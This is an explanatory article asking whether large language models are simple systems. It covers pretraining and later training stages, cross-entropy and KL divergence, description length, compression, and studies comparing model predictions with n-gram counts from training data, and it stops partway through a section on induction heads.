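# Are large language models simple systems? What pretraining and human-feedback fine-tuning imply about their behaviour

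## What would it mean for a language model to be simple?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the estimates fit a huge collection of writing, then adjust the numbers further so that the program answers questions and follows instructions. People usually summarize this process by saying that the model first learned to predict text and then human feedback made it helpful.

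Some people conclude that a language model must be a simple system because its training can be described briefly. They think it repeats what was common in its training text, adjusted towards what human raters liked, and that anyone who understands this can roughly predict what it will do. Others reply that simple procedures can produce very complicated things. Part of the disagreement is about the word "simple", which can describe the training, the trained network, the text it produces, or how well an observer can predict that text.

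### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Given a context, meaning the text so far, a model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and together form the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

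To generate text from such a model, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the next token has a 0.77 probability of being "the". The program repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. Chatbots write everything this way, including essays and working software. Whoever runs the model can also shift probability toward the most likely tokens before each draw. At the extreme, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same context always gives the same text. Jurafsky and Martin warn that text generated this way tends to be generic and repetitive.

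The part that turns a context into a distribution is nearly always a transformer, a type of neural network. It replaces each token with a list of numbers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, the larger of which uses 5,120 numbers per token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 64 in that model. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens' lists into each token's list, and a second operation then transforms each list on its own. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores to probabilities. The computation uses stored numbers called weights, about 32 billion in this model, which start out random and get their final values from training.

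### How developers train one

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous corpus, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning, which the phrase "pretraining, then human feedback" leaves out, applies the same procedure to a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. The last stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which a rater, usually a person, has marked one as better, and trains the model to produce the better kind. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to score replies as human raters would, and then train the language model to earn high scores.

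Recent models are trained in more than three stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. It comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The figures below are for the 32-billion version of Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
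|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, plus mathematics, code, question-answering and instruction data | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs whose weights the team averaged |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, mixed with mid-training data | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with written-out reasoning and an answer | 2.25 million examples |
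| Preference tuning | Prompts, each with a better and a worse reply | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with a program or another model to score the replies | About 105,000 prompts |

On a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, the first three stages took about 47 days and the last three about nine. The first three all consist of next-token prediction, and Ettinger and colleagues call the resulting model "Olmo 3 Base". Strictly, a base model is one that has only been pretrained, but Olmo 3 Base has also been through mid-training, on data that include instructions and reasoning traces the team added to prepare for the later stages. In the 7-billion-parameter version, mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, yet it raised the average score on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Anyone who assumes that a published base model shows what raw internet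 text produces will probably misjudge it.

Olmo 3 Think's recipe uses less human feedback than the popular summary suggests, and none of its six stages consists of learning from people's ratings of replies. For the preference pairs, the team took the better reply from Qwen 3 32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the worse one from a model of the same family about fifty times smaller. No person compared the two. In the reinforcement learning stage, roughly four-fifths of the prompts concern mathematics, code or instructions with checkable constraints, so a program can test the reply. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The remaining prompts are general chat, and another language model scores the replies. Human preferences may well still reach Olmo 3 Think indirectly, through the models that wrote its examples and graded its answers.

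Other developers use the same stages in different proportions, and sometimes in a different order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model built on AMD hardware, lists the same six stages. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* went through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1.9 trillion of mid-training. Its developers then used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies, each on its own domain, such as search or tool use, and merged the copies' weights into one model. Only then did they do supervised fine-tuning, on 330 billion tokens. Some of the pretraining text was machine-generated, since the model family's data include roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

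The relative size of the training stages varies too. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens for everything from supervised fine-tuning onwards, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. That model's mid-training was about 2.5% the size of its pretraining. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figure was 40%, with 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training and 8 trillion of pretraining.

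"Trained on web text" is a similar abbreviation. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. They sorted these into 480 groups by topic and quality. To help decide how much to take from each topic, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula to the results. Although the rule for updating the weights fits on one line, the procedure people used to choose the training data takes many pages to describe.

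### Surprise, divergence and description length

Arguments about simplicity in language models lean on three quantities, all measured in bits.

The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise and one with probability 1/8 carries 3. In the textbook example, the model's surprise is about 1.2 bits if the next word turns out to be "all" and 3.6 bits if it is "that". The word has its technical meaning here and implies nothing about feelings. Averaged over the tokens of a text, surprise gives the cross-entropy loss, which is the number that pretraining pushes down. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

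KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. If events really follow the distribution *P* and a forecaster uses *Q* instead, the divergence is the extra surprise per event that the mistake costs on average:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose a coin is fair and the forecaster gives heads a probability of 3/4. The divergence is then ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits per toss. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also not symmetric. If the coin lands heads with probability 3/4 and the forecaster believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.19 bits per toss.

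The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. The string 010101… with a million digits has a very short description, because the 18-character (144-bit) Python command `print("01"*500000)` produces it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits. Switching to another programming language changes the description length by at most an amount that does not depend on the object. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so in practice we can only find upper bounds. For a language model, the obvious upper bound is the size of the weights file plus the small program that runs it. The weights file for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* takes up 758 gigabytes, or about 6 trillion bits. We cannot tell from the file size alone whether a far shorter program would behave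 in the same way.

### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls a language model simple may mean that its training recipe is short. A few formulas do cover what each stage optimises, and one of them, next-token prediction, is used for nearly all the training tokens. But the recipe is short only if we leave out the data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts the pretraining text of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes, well over a thousand times the size of the finished weights. The question is then how much each formula determines about the resulting model, and how much depends on the data and the details of the training run.

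A stronger claim is that the learned function, the rule by which the trained weights map any context to a probability distribution over the next token, has a short description. A short training recipe does not guarantee this. "Toss a coin a million times and write down what happens" is a very short recipe, but its output can hardly be compressed at all. The training corpus supplies information much as the tosses do, although text is far more regular and a network might keep only the regularities. The claim therefore depends on how many bits are needed to describe a trained network, and on whether training favours networks that need few.

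Another claim is that a person could write down a few rules that approximately reproduce the model's outputs. One example is the n-gram rule, which predicts the next token in proportion to how often it followed the last few tokens in the training corpus. This rule is easy to explain, but its full description is long because it includes an enormous table of counts. It may also match the model on most tokens but fail on the ones that matter, such as the digits of an answer to a sum. How often such rules agree with real models is an empirical question, as is whether the models make the mistakes we would expect from next-token training.

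Finally, "simple" may mean that the behaviour is predictable, so that an observer can say in advance what the model will do, with less work than it takes to run the model and look. A system can be predictable in this sense even if its individual outputs are random. The distribution of throws of a fair die is known exactly, although nobody can predict the next throw, and with a language model too the sensible thing to predict is how often it does something. A system can also be predictable without having a short description. Listing the position and speed of every molecule in a litre of air would take an astronomical number of bits, yet a one-line law gives the pressure to good accuracy.

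Conversely, a tiny recipe can produce unpredictable results. The best-known examples are cellular automata. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that determines the next row from the current one. Under Rule 110 (its number in a standard catalogue of 256 such rules), a cell is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now. The one exception is that a black cell between two black neighbours turns white. Eight bits specify the rule. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows over the first five steps into 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

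In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, provided the starting row encodes the program against a suitable repeating background. Therefore no method can tell, for every such starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Such a method would also reveal whether any given computer program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. Rule 110's recipe is one sentence, its function has an eight-bit description, and the rule reproduces every row without error, but no general method can predict its long-run behaviour.

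Language models resemble cellular automata in that their output becomes their input. Jurafsky and Martin point out that during pretraining the model always continues from the real text, whatever it predicted at the previous step. In use, it continues from its own earlier tokens. Replies averaged more than 10,000 tokens during the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think, and each token took another pass through this loop. Someone who knew exactly how the model produces its next token would still have to work out the ten-thousandth, and sampling a different token early on can lead to a very different reply.

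The comparison proves little about actual models, however, because it shows only that a short recipe does not guarantee predictable behaviour. Something with a short recipe can still be perfectly predictable, as the million alternating digits are. Even Rule 110 has predictable parts. If it starts from a single black cell, the pattern's left edge moves exactly one cell per step forever, and nothing to the right of the starting cell ever turns black. A two-line argument from the rule proves both facts, so there is no need to run it. For language models, predictability therefore has to be examined one kind of behaviour at a time. There is no reason to expect it to be equally easy to forecast the average loss of a model not yet trained, its score on a particular test, its reply to an unusual request and its conduct after further training on a narrow task.

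## What does pretraining estimate?

Over trillions of tokens, the small weight adjustments of pretraining push towards a definite mathematical target, and a little algebra identifies it.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, complains that many explanations use the same letter P for several different distributions. Here "the source" means the unknown distribution of the kind of text the developers collected. The corpus is a finite sample from the source, and the frequencies observed in it form a second distribution. The third is the distribution the model computes with its current weights. Training compares the model's distribution with the corpus, but developers want it to resemble the source.

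### From the probability of a text to the loss

A language model outputs probabilities for one token at a time, but these fix the probability of any whole text. By the chain rule of probability, a sequence is as probable as the product of its steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

In the textbook example, the continuation "all the" after "So long and thanks for" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or 0.34. The rule is exact and assumes nothing about language. It also lets a model compute the probability of any hundred-token text from a hundred next-token distributions. Nobody could list the probabilities of all such texts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ of them by Aboulalaâ's count.

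Statisticians usually fit a distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. For a corpus, that probability is a product of trillions of numbers below one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which weights are best. Flip the sign, divide by the number of tokens *N*, and the result is the cross-entropy loss:

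Loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(actual next token | its context)

Making the corpus as probable as possible and making its average surprise as small as possible are therefore the same task.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that at each position only the probability of the correct token enters the loss. The other tokens matter only because all the probabilities must add up to one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the same loss as a KL divergence, measured from a distribution that puts all its probability on the token that occurred. This is a strange target for a single position, since words other than "all" can follow "So long and thanks for". But the algorithm has no better target because, as *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) stresses, training data contain sampled continuations, never the full distribution they came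 from. The model can only learn a sensible spread of probabilities by averaging over many positions.

### One context, ten occurrences

Suppose the context "The cat sat on the" occurs ten times in a corpus, followed by "mat" six times, "floor" three times and "sofa" once. Different forecasts of the next word have the following average losses.

| Probability of mat / floor / sofa | Average loss (bits) | Excess over the minimum |
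|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 1/3 / 1/3 / 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.52 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | infinite | infinite |

The first figure is 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 1.295 before rounding. No forecast can do better. To see why, write *P* for the observed frequencies and *Q* for the forecast, and split the average loss in two:

−Σ P log₂ Q = −Σ P log₂ P + Σ P log₂ (P/Q)

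The first term on the right is the entropy of the observed frequencies, which the model cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from *P* to *Q*, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the forecast equals the frequencies. The uniform guess has a loss of 1.585 bits, which is 0.29 bits more than the best forecast, and this difference is its KL divergence. The ten observed endings are about 7.4 times as probable under the best forecast as under the uniform one.

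The loss is lowest for a model that matches the proportions of the three words, which counts against the popular idea that a language model repeats whatever was most common. The forecast in the third row correctly makes "mat" the favourite, yet it does worse than one that treats the three words as equally likely. A program that always picks the likeliest token will always write "mat", but that method of generating text is chosen after training.

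The same split holds for the whole corpus, context by context, because the total loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs.

### Why the best answer for the corpus is nearly useless

If a model could set its forecast for each context independently, it would minimise the loss by outputting the frequencies of the tokens that followed that exact context in the training data. These frequencies are the empirical next-token distribution, which looks quite sensible for "The cat sat on the".

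The difficulty is that long contexts seldom repeat. With the 250,624-token vocabulary of the K2-Horizon models, there are about 16 quadrillion possible three-token sequences, roughly a thousand for every token in the largest model's pretraining run. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but real text also contains a great many different sequences. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes an index for counting token sequences of any length, reports at least 2 quadrillion different sequences in a collection of 5 trillion tokens. The collection contains at most 5 trillion sequences of any one length, so at least three-quarters of the 2 quadrillion must be more than 100 tokens long. A passage that long seldom appears twice unless someone copied it, and developers remove many of the copies before training.

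When a context occurs only once in a corpus, the empirical distribution gives probability 1 to the token that followed it, so the entropy is zero. Most contexts of hundreds of tokens occur only once, even in a large corpus, so the lowest possible loss on that corpus is close to zero. The model that achieves this loss is a copy of the corpus, arranged as a lookup table.

The table fails almost immediately on new text. Usually the context isn't in the table. If it is, but a different token follows, the table gives that token a probability of zero. The chain rule multiplies the token probabilities together, so the whole text then gets probability zero too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in early count-based language models, along with a traditional repair called Laplace smoothing, which adds one to every count. With a modern vocabulary, this repair would cut the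 probability of "mat" in the example above from 0.6 to 7/250,634, which is less than 0.003%, and give nearly all the probability to words that never followed that context.

Trained networks avoid this because they use the same weights for every context, so they cannot treat contexts independently. A transformer turns each context into a list of numbers, and it has another list of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Contexts with similar lists therefore get similar forecasts. If the network gives "The kitten settled down on the" nearly the same list as "The cat sat on the", the ten endings observed after the cat phrase will also shape the forecast for the kitten phrase, even if the kitten phrase never occurs in the corpus.

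Nothing in the loss requires the two lists to be similar, though. Changing a trained model's predictions only for contexts that never occur in the corpus leaves its training loss the same. Countless functions therefore have the same loss, including the lookup table with arbitrary answers for contexts outside the corpus, so the objective cannot explain why a model responds sensibly to a new sentence. The explanation has to involve the architecture and the optimiser, which is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, as Aboulalaâ notes.

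It also has to involve the data. Text has recurring regularities, and a weight change that captures one lowers the loss across many contexts. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences whose last word is easier to predict with some knowledge, such as that roses and peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, or that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Capturing unwanted regularities lowers the loss too. Their list also includes "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors with men.

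Aboulalaâ attributes a model's ability to give probability to new sentences partly to the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the corpus, and it has no term for text outside the corpus. A smooth network therefore has to spread some probability around the training examples, including to new sentences. But the lookup table also covers everything in the corpus, so the argument depends on the network's smoothness, and the divergence merely permits the spread. Giving probability to unseen text also leaves less for the corpus, which raises the divergence.

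The finite-corpus argument is too pessimistic when developers go through their text only once. Every batch is then new to the model, so the average update lowers the expected loss on the source as well as on the particular corpus. The training run therefore has the right objective, but each update still rests on one observed token per context, and the network still determines how that observation changes the forecasts for other contexts.

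### What the distribution describes

At best, then, pretraining approximates the next-token distribution of the source. Suppose that 30% of the people who write "I looked out of the window and it was" continue with "raining", and the rest with "sunny". The entropy of the next word is 0.88 bits, and no amount of training on these words can bring the loss below that. The writers themselves were not uncertain, because they had all looked, but the corpus doesn't record the weather they saw before they wrote.

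*When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* generalises the point. What people write next depends on facts, intentions, beliefs and social setting as well as on the words so far, and a text corpus leaves most of this out. Writing *s* for the missing circumstances, the distribution available from text alone is

P(next | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(next | text, s)

Statisticians call this a marginal distribution. It mixes the distributions of many writers in many situations, weighted by how likely each situation is given the text so far.

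*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "the average of the internet" among its misconceptions because pretraining learns a distribution over continuations. Given a mixture in which half the relevant texts are legal contracts and half are love letters, a good model will write a contract half the time and a love letter the other half, and should rarely write something in between. Context changes the proportions, often very quickly. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a story set in a bar, where a predictor that has only the last few words may expect a "three course menu", but one that still has the earlier mention of the bar can rule it out. The model's own output also becomes context, so after a few words of contract it will probably continue the contract.

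Sometimes the text suggests the wrong situation. Suppose a sentence about a drug ends in "safe" when the writer means adults and "dangerous" when the writer means infants, and 95% of the texts with this wording are about adults. A perfect predictor gives "safe" a probability of 95%. If a parent types the same words about a baby, that prediction is confident and wrong, and a bigger network would make the same one. *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a small model with two hidden situations. Even a predictor of unlimited capacity can be overconfident, because the error comes from a variable missing from the text, not from poor optimisation.

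More information in the context does help. Corielli represents retrieved documents and tools as an extra yes-or-no signal that is right with some probability between one half and one. In the drug example, by Bayes' rule, a note that reads "infant" and is right 90% of the time raises the probability of "dangerous" from 5% to only 32%. A note that is right 99% of the time raises it to 84%.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a related limit on recovering what a speaker meant. They split the uncertainty about meaning that remains after hearing an utterance into a part that persists even when the listener has the context, and a part that only the context can remove. No method that works from the utterance alone can remove the second part, however much text it has trained on. For example, Mandarin speakers often omit pronouns.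 If a sentence without a subject fits "I" and "she" equally well, nobody can guess the right one more than half the time from that sentence alone. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because its "context" includes the earlier conversation, which a language model usually has. The limit matters most where the surrounding text does not mention the relevant circumstances.

The loss also contains no separate term for accuracy. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability "means typical, not correct", so a common mistake gets the probability with which people write it in that context. Models still learn many accurate facts because these often help to predict text.

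### Contexts unlike the corpus

The loss weights each context by its frequency, so rare contexts barely affect it. If a certain kind of request accounts for one token in a million, predicting those tokens worse by 10 bits each raises the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token. Contexts that never occur have no effect. The frequencies are those in the training corpus after developers have filtered and reweighted it, so a topic that is common in the world can still count for little.

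Small errors inside familiar contexts can matter too, because they can recur with every token generated. Aboulalaâ imagines a model that puts 3% of its probability on implausible tokens at every step. If it divides the other 97% perfectly, its loss is only log₂(1/0.97), or 0.044 bits per token, above the minimum. But the chance of drawing 500 tokens without a single implausible one is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, about one in four million. Each bad token then becomes part of the input for everything after it, and may lead the model into contexts where training provided little guidance. This is one reason chatbot operators usually discard the least likely tokens before each draw. A common method keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

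Two models with almost the same average loss can write very different text. The average loss summarises well how a model predicts text like its corpus, but it is a poor guide to how well the model predicts other kinds of text.

### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can compress it, and the loss can also be read as the size of the compressed file. This interpretation goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948.

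The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it according to the model's forecast, so that "mat" gets 0 to 0.6, "floor" 0.6 to 0.9 and "sofa" 0.9 to 1. If the next word is "floor", the encoder keeps the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 and divides it according to the forecast for the following word. Each step multiplies the interval's width by the probability of the token that occurred, so by the chain rule the final width is the model's probability for the whole text. A binary number that picks out an interval of width *p* needs about −log₂ *p* bits, which is the total surprise. A receiver with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions. Encoding the cat sentences with a uniform forecast wastes 0.29 bits each time.

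Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights from Google DeepMind. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and fed the data to the model in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla reduced the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for the common program gzip. Its training data included Wikipedia, which probably flatters that figure. The other results were more surprising, since Chinchilla had trained mainly on text. It got the images down to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, while the specialised formats PNG and FLAC managed 58.5% and 30.3%. (These come from the paper's table of results. Its abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

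Later work has narrowed the claim about audio. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same approach to a wider range of recordings and found that FLAC compressed them more than the language models did in nearly all cases. On 8-bit bird recordings, for example, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold, while the language models shrank them about fourfold. The models compressed more than FLAC on two of the 8-bit datasets. Skill at predicting text carries over to some other kinds of data, but it seems hard to say in advance which.

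The smaller networks that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia illustrate the same point about unfamiliar contexts. One with 3.2 million weights compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its size, much better than gzip. When it was used to compress the images, the resulting files were more than twice as large as the originals, which could not have been predicted from its loss on Wikipedia.

These compression results do not show that the model itself is simple. A receiver cannot decode anything without the model, so a fair count includes the weights. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which brings the compressed size of the single gigabyte of text to about 14,000% of the original. Counting the weights, compression would save space only on a vastly larger collection. In principle, the sender and receiver could avoid transmitting the weights by starting from the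 same untrained network and training it in step as the data arrive. The message would then consist of the training program and the encoded tokens. Delétang and colleagues mention this option but did not use it, because both sides would have to carry out the training.

File sizes show that a trained model is far from the lookup table. Even compressed at the rate Chinchilla achieves on Wikipedia, the 23.7 terabytes of pretraining text for the smaller Olmo 3 model would still take up about 2 terabytes, while the model's weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The network must therefore have lost most of the detail in its corpus. It still has room for some 110 billion bits of regularities and memorised passages, and the formula for the loss does not determine which ones it keeps.

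## Do simple rules reproduce what models predict?

If the patterns a language model learns from its training data amount to a few short rules, a person could write them down and predict the model's output without running it. Some researchers test this by comparing a model's predictions with counts from its training data. Others examine the network's internals to try to work out what it computes.

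### Counting what came next

The most direct rule is to find the longest stretch at the end of the context that also occurs in the corpus, and to predict whatever followed it there. *Infini-gram* tests this rule on an index of 360 billion tokens that excluded documents overlapping with the test texts. The rule gave 47% of the tokens in human-written documents a probability above one half, compared with 29% for a rule limited to the last four tokens. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the full rule did so for more than 75% of tokens. It was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus" and stock phrases such as "born in", but poor at recalling facts.

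These figures measure how well counting predicts human text. The team also tried the rule on text written by several language models of the time, the largest being Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. Its predictions matched the models' text about as often as human text, and more often when the models always chose their most likely token.

The counts also contain information that the networks lack. GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, was trained on the same text that the index covered, yet mixing the counts into its predictions cut its loss on new text from 2.70 to 2.55 bits per token. But in preliminary trials, using the mixture to generate longer text seemed to make the text worse, because the counts sometimes favoured an irrelevant token and the text after it then went wrong.

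### Choosing a rule for each token

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used more flexible rules and compared them directly with a model's next-token distributions. Each rule keeps, drops or marginalises each of the last few tokens. Marginalising a token means allowing any token in its place. For the context "the tired dog", keeping every token gives the frequencies of the tokens that followed that phrase in the training data. Dropping "tired" gives the frequencies after "the dog". Marginalising "tired" pools the frequencies after every three-token phrase that starts with "the" and ends with "dog", such as "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules.

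Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-4. He ran it on 100 new stories, about 22,000 tokens in all, and for each token found the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. He measured closeness by the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no token is possible under both. In the cat-on-the-mat example, the uniform guess is 0.27 away from the observed frequencies.

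The closest rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same next token 78% of the time on the stories, or 79% with a slightly different measure of distance. For a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia, they agreed 68% of the time. The models' top predictions matched the actual next token less often, about 70% of the time on the stories and 55% on Wikipedia.

It would be easy to conclude that 378 rules can stand in for the network. They can't, because Nguyen picked the rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. His results for TinyStories show how much this matters:

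| Tokens of context | Rules to choose from | Agreement with the best rule for each token | Agreement with one fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 89 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 378 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

The fixed rule is the longest-match rule, limited to the last few tokens. Anyone with the counts can apply it without looking at the model. With seven tokens of context, it agrees with the model on 57% of tokens in the stories and 44% in Wikipedia. Agreement hardly improves beyond five tokens of context, while the best-rule column keeps rising. Some of that rise comes just from having more rules to choose from.

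Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, would agree with any model 100% of the time. He replies that the average distance between his rules' predictions and the model's whole distribution fell from 0.74 to 0.27 as he added context, and that such crude rules would not show this improvement. His reply is fair, but 0.27 is still about the distance between the cat frequencies and a uniform guess.

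The choice of rule can also carry a lot of information. Naming one rule out of 378 takes up to 8.6 bits, while encoding these stories with the model takes an average of about 1.6 bits per token. Naming a new rule at every token might therefore take more bits than encoding the stories with the model.

Nguyen therefore calls his results descriptive. He can find a rule that comes close to a given prediction once he has seen the prediction. Explaining it would require saying in advance which rule applies and why, which he leaves for future work. In his terms, the form of a prediction may be simple even if the selection of that form is complex.

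He did find a sign of when some rule will fit. He trained the model five times on the same data in different orders and compared the predictions for about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Where the five runs agreed, one of the rules was usually close to their predictions, even if the context was rare in the training data. Where the runs disagreed, a poor fit was inevitable, since no single rule can match five different predictions. But the close fit where they agreed is a real finding, because the runs could have agreed on something that no n-gram rule captures. The test doesn't show which rule will fit, and it requires training the model several times.

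The kind of rule that fits also changes during training. Early on, the model's predictions moved towards rules with short contexts. Later they moved away from rules that use up to four tokens and kept approaching those that use six or seven. In a separate experiment, Nguyen trained a larger model on the stories for ten passes, which let it memorise them. Its predictions from short contexts eventually got worse, even on the training stories, which suggests that memorising long passages took up capacity the model had been using for shorter regularities.

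Nguyen doubts that n-gram rules could account for the best models, even those of 2024. He gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. But within the small range of model sizes he tested, the rules matched the predictions of a model nearly nine times larger just as often, even though that model predicted the stories better.

### Exact counts in larger models

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made a stricter comparison that did not involve choosing among rules. The empirical next-token distribution minimises the pretraining loss, so he measured how close real models come to it. He used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and counted what followed each test context in their entire training corpus.

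Izzo drew about 84,000 contexts, spread across lengths from 1 to 64 tokens and across frequencies from a single occurrence to more than a million. A random sample would have been nearly useless, since almost all long contexts occur only once. For 20% of the contexts drawn, the model matched the counts nearly perfectly, with a variational distance of at most 0.0056. Agreement generally improved with model size and the amount of training. However, the 20% figure applies to a deliberately balanced sample, and ordinary text has a very different mix of contexts.

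Most of the close matches were pieces of code, markup or templates that recur many times with the same continuation. The poor matches formed a long tail, and in the worst tenth for the largest model, the median context had occurred only twice. One such context ends "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" and occurs once, so the counts give a probability of 1 to whatever happened to come next. The model spread its probability over many tokens, which is a better forecast. Much of the tail therefore comes from contexts too rare for their counts to give good predictions.

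Other mismatches are harder to excuse. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model's distance from the counts grew with the variety of the continuations (rank correlation 0.81). One example is a code fragment that declares a private text field and stops just before the field's name. It occurs 14,151 times, followed by many different names, yet the model's distribution was 0.79 away from the counts. Izzo found that the model handled such uncertainty better when the context was longer.

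Izzo also tested three possible causes of the gap in general. One was that Pythia had learned the frequencies for contexts at the start of a block, since its training text came in blocks of 2,048 tokens and every context it trained on began at the start of one. When he counted contexts that began one token later, or half a block later, the match was almost the same.

Another suspect was the length of the lists of numbers that the transformer multiplies in its last step. Lists that are too short cannot express every combination of distributions. Izzo searched directly for lists of 2,560 numbers, the length used in one of the mid-sized models, that would reproduce the counts for his sample. They came far closer than any trained model did, so the lists seem long enough and the difficulty probably arises earlier in the network. (The sample was tiny compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions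 made in training, so this is not certain.)

Finally, Izzo compared models trained on the same corpus with different random starting weights and the text in a different order. At 70 million weights, two such runs differed more from each other than from the counts, but at the two larger sizes he compared, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts. Separate runs therefore seem to share some of their departures from the counts, and he could not fully explain why.

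The two largest Pythia models in the study started from wrongly specified weights, which may have reduced their performance. Every test context also came from the training data, because exact counts exist only for those contexts. The results therefore do not show how a model handles new text, which is most of the text it processes in use.

### Rules that use only the context

Corpus counts also miss any information a model uses from the text it is currently processing. Suppose an article mentions "Michael Jordan" and the name "Michael" appears again a page later. An n-gram rule with a short context will divide its probability among "Jordan", "Jackson" and other continuations according to their frequency in the corpus. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this example to introduce induction heads, a mechanism that predicts "Jordan" from the earlier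 mention in the article.

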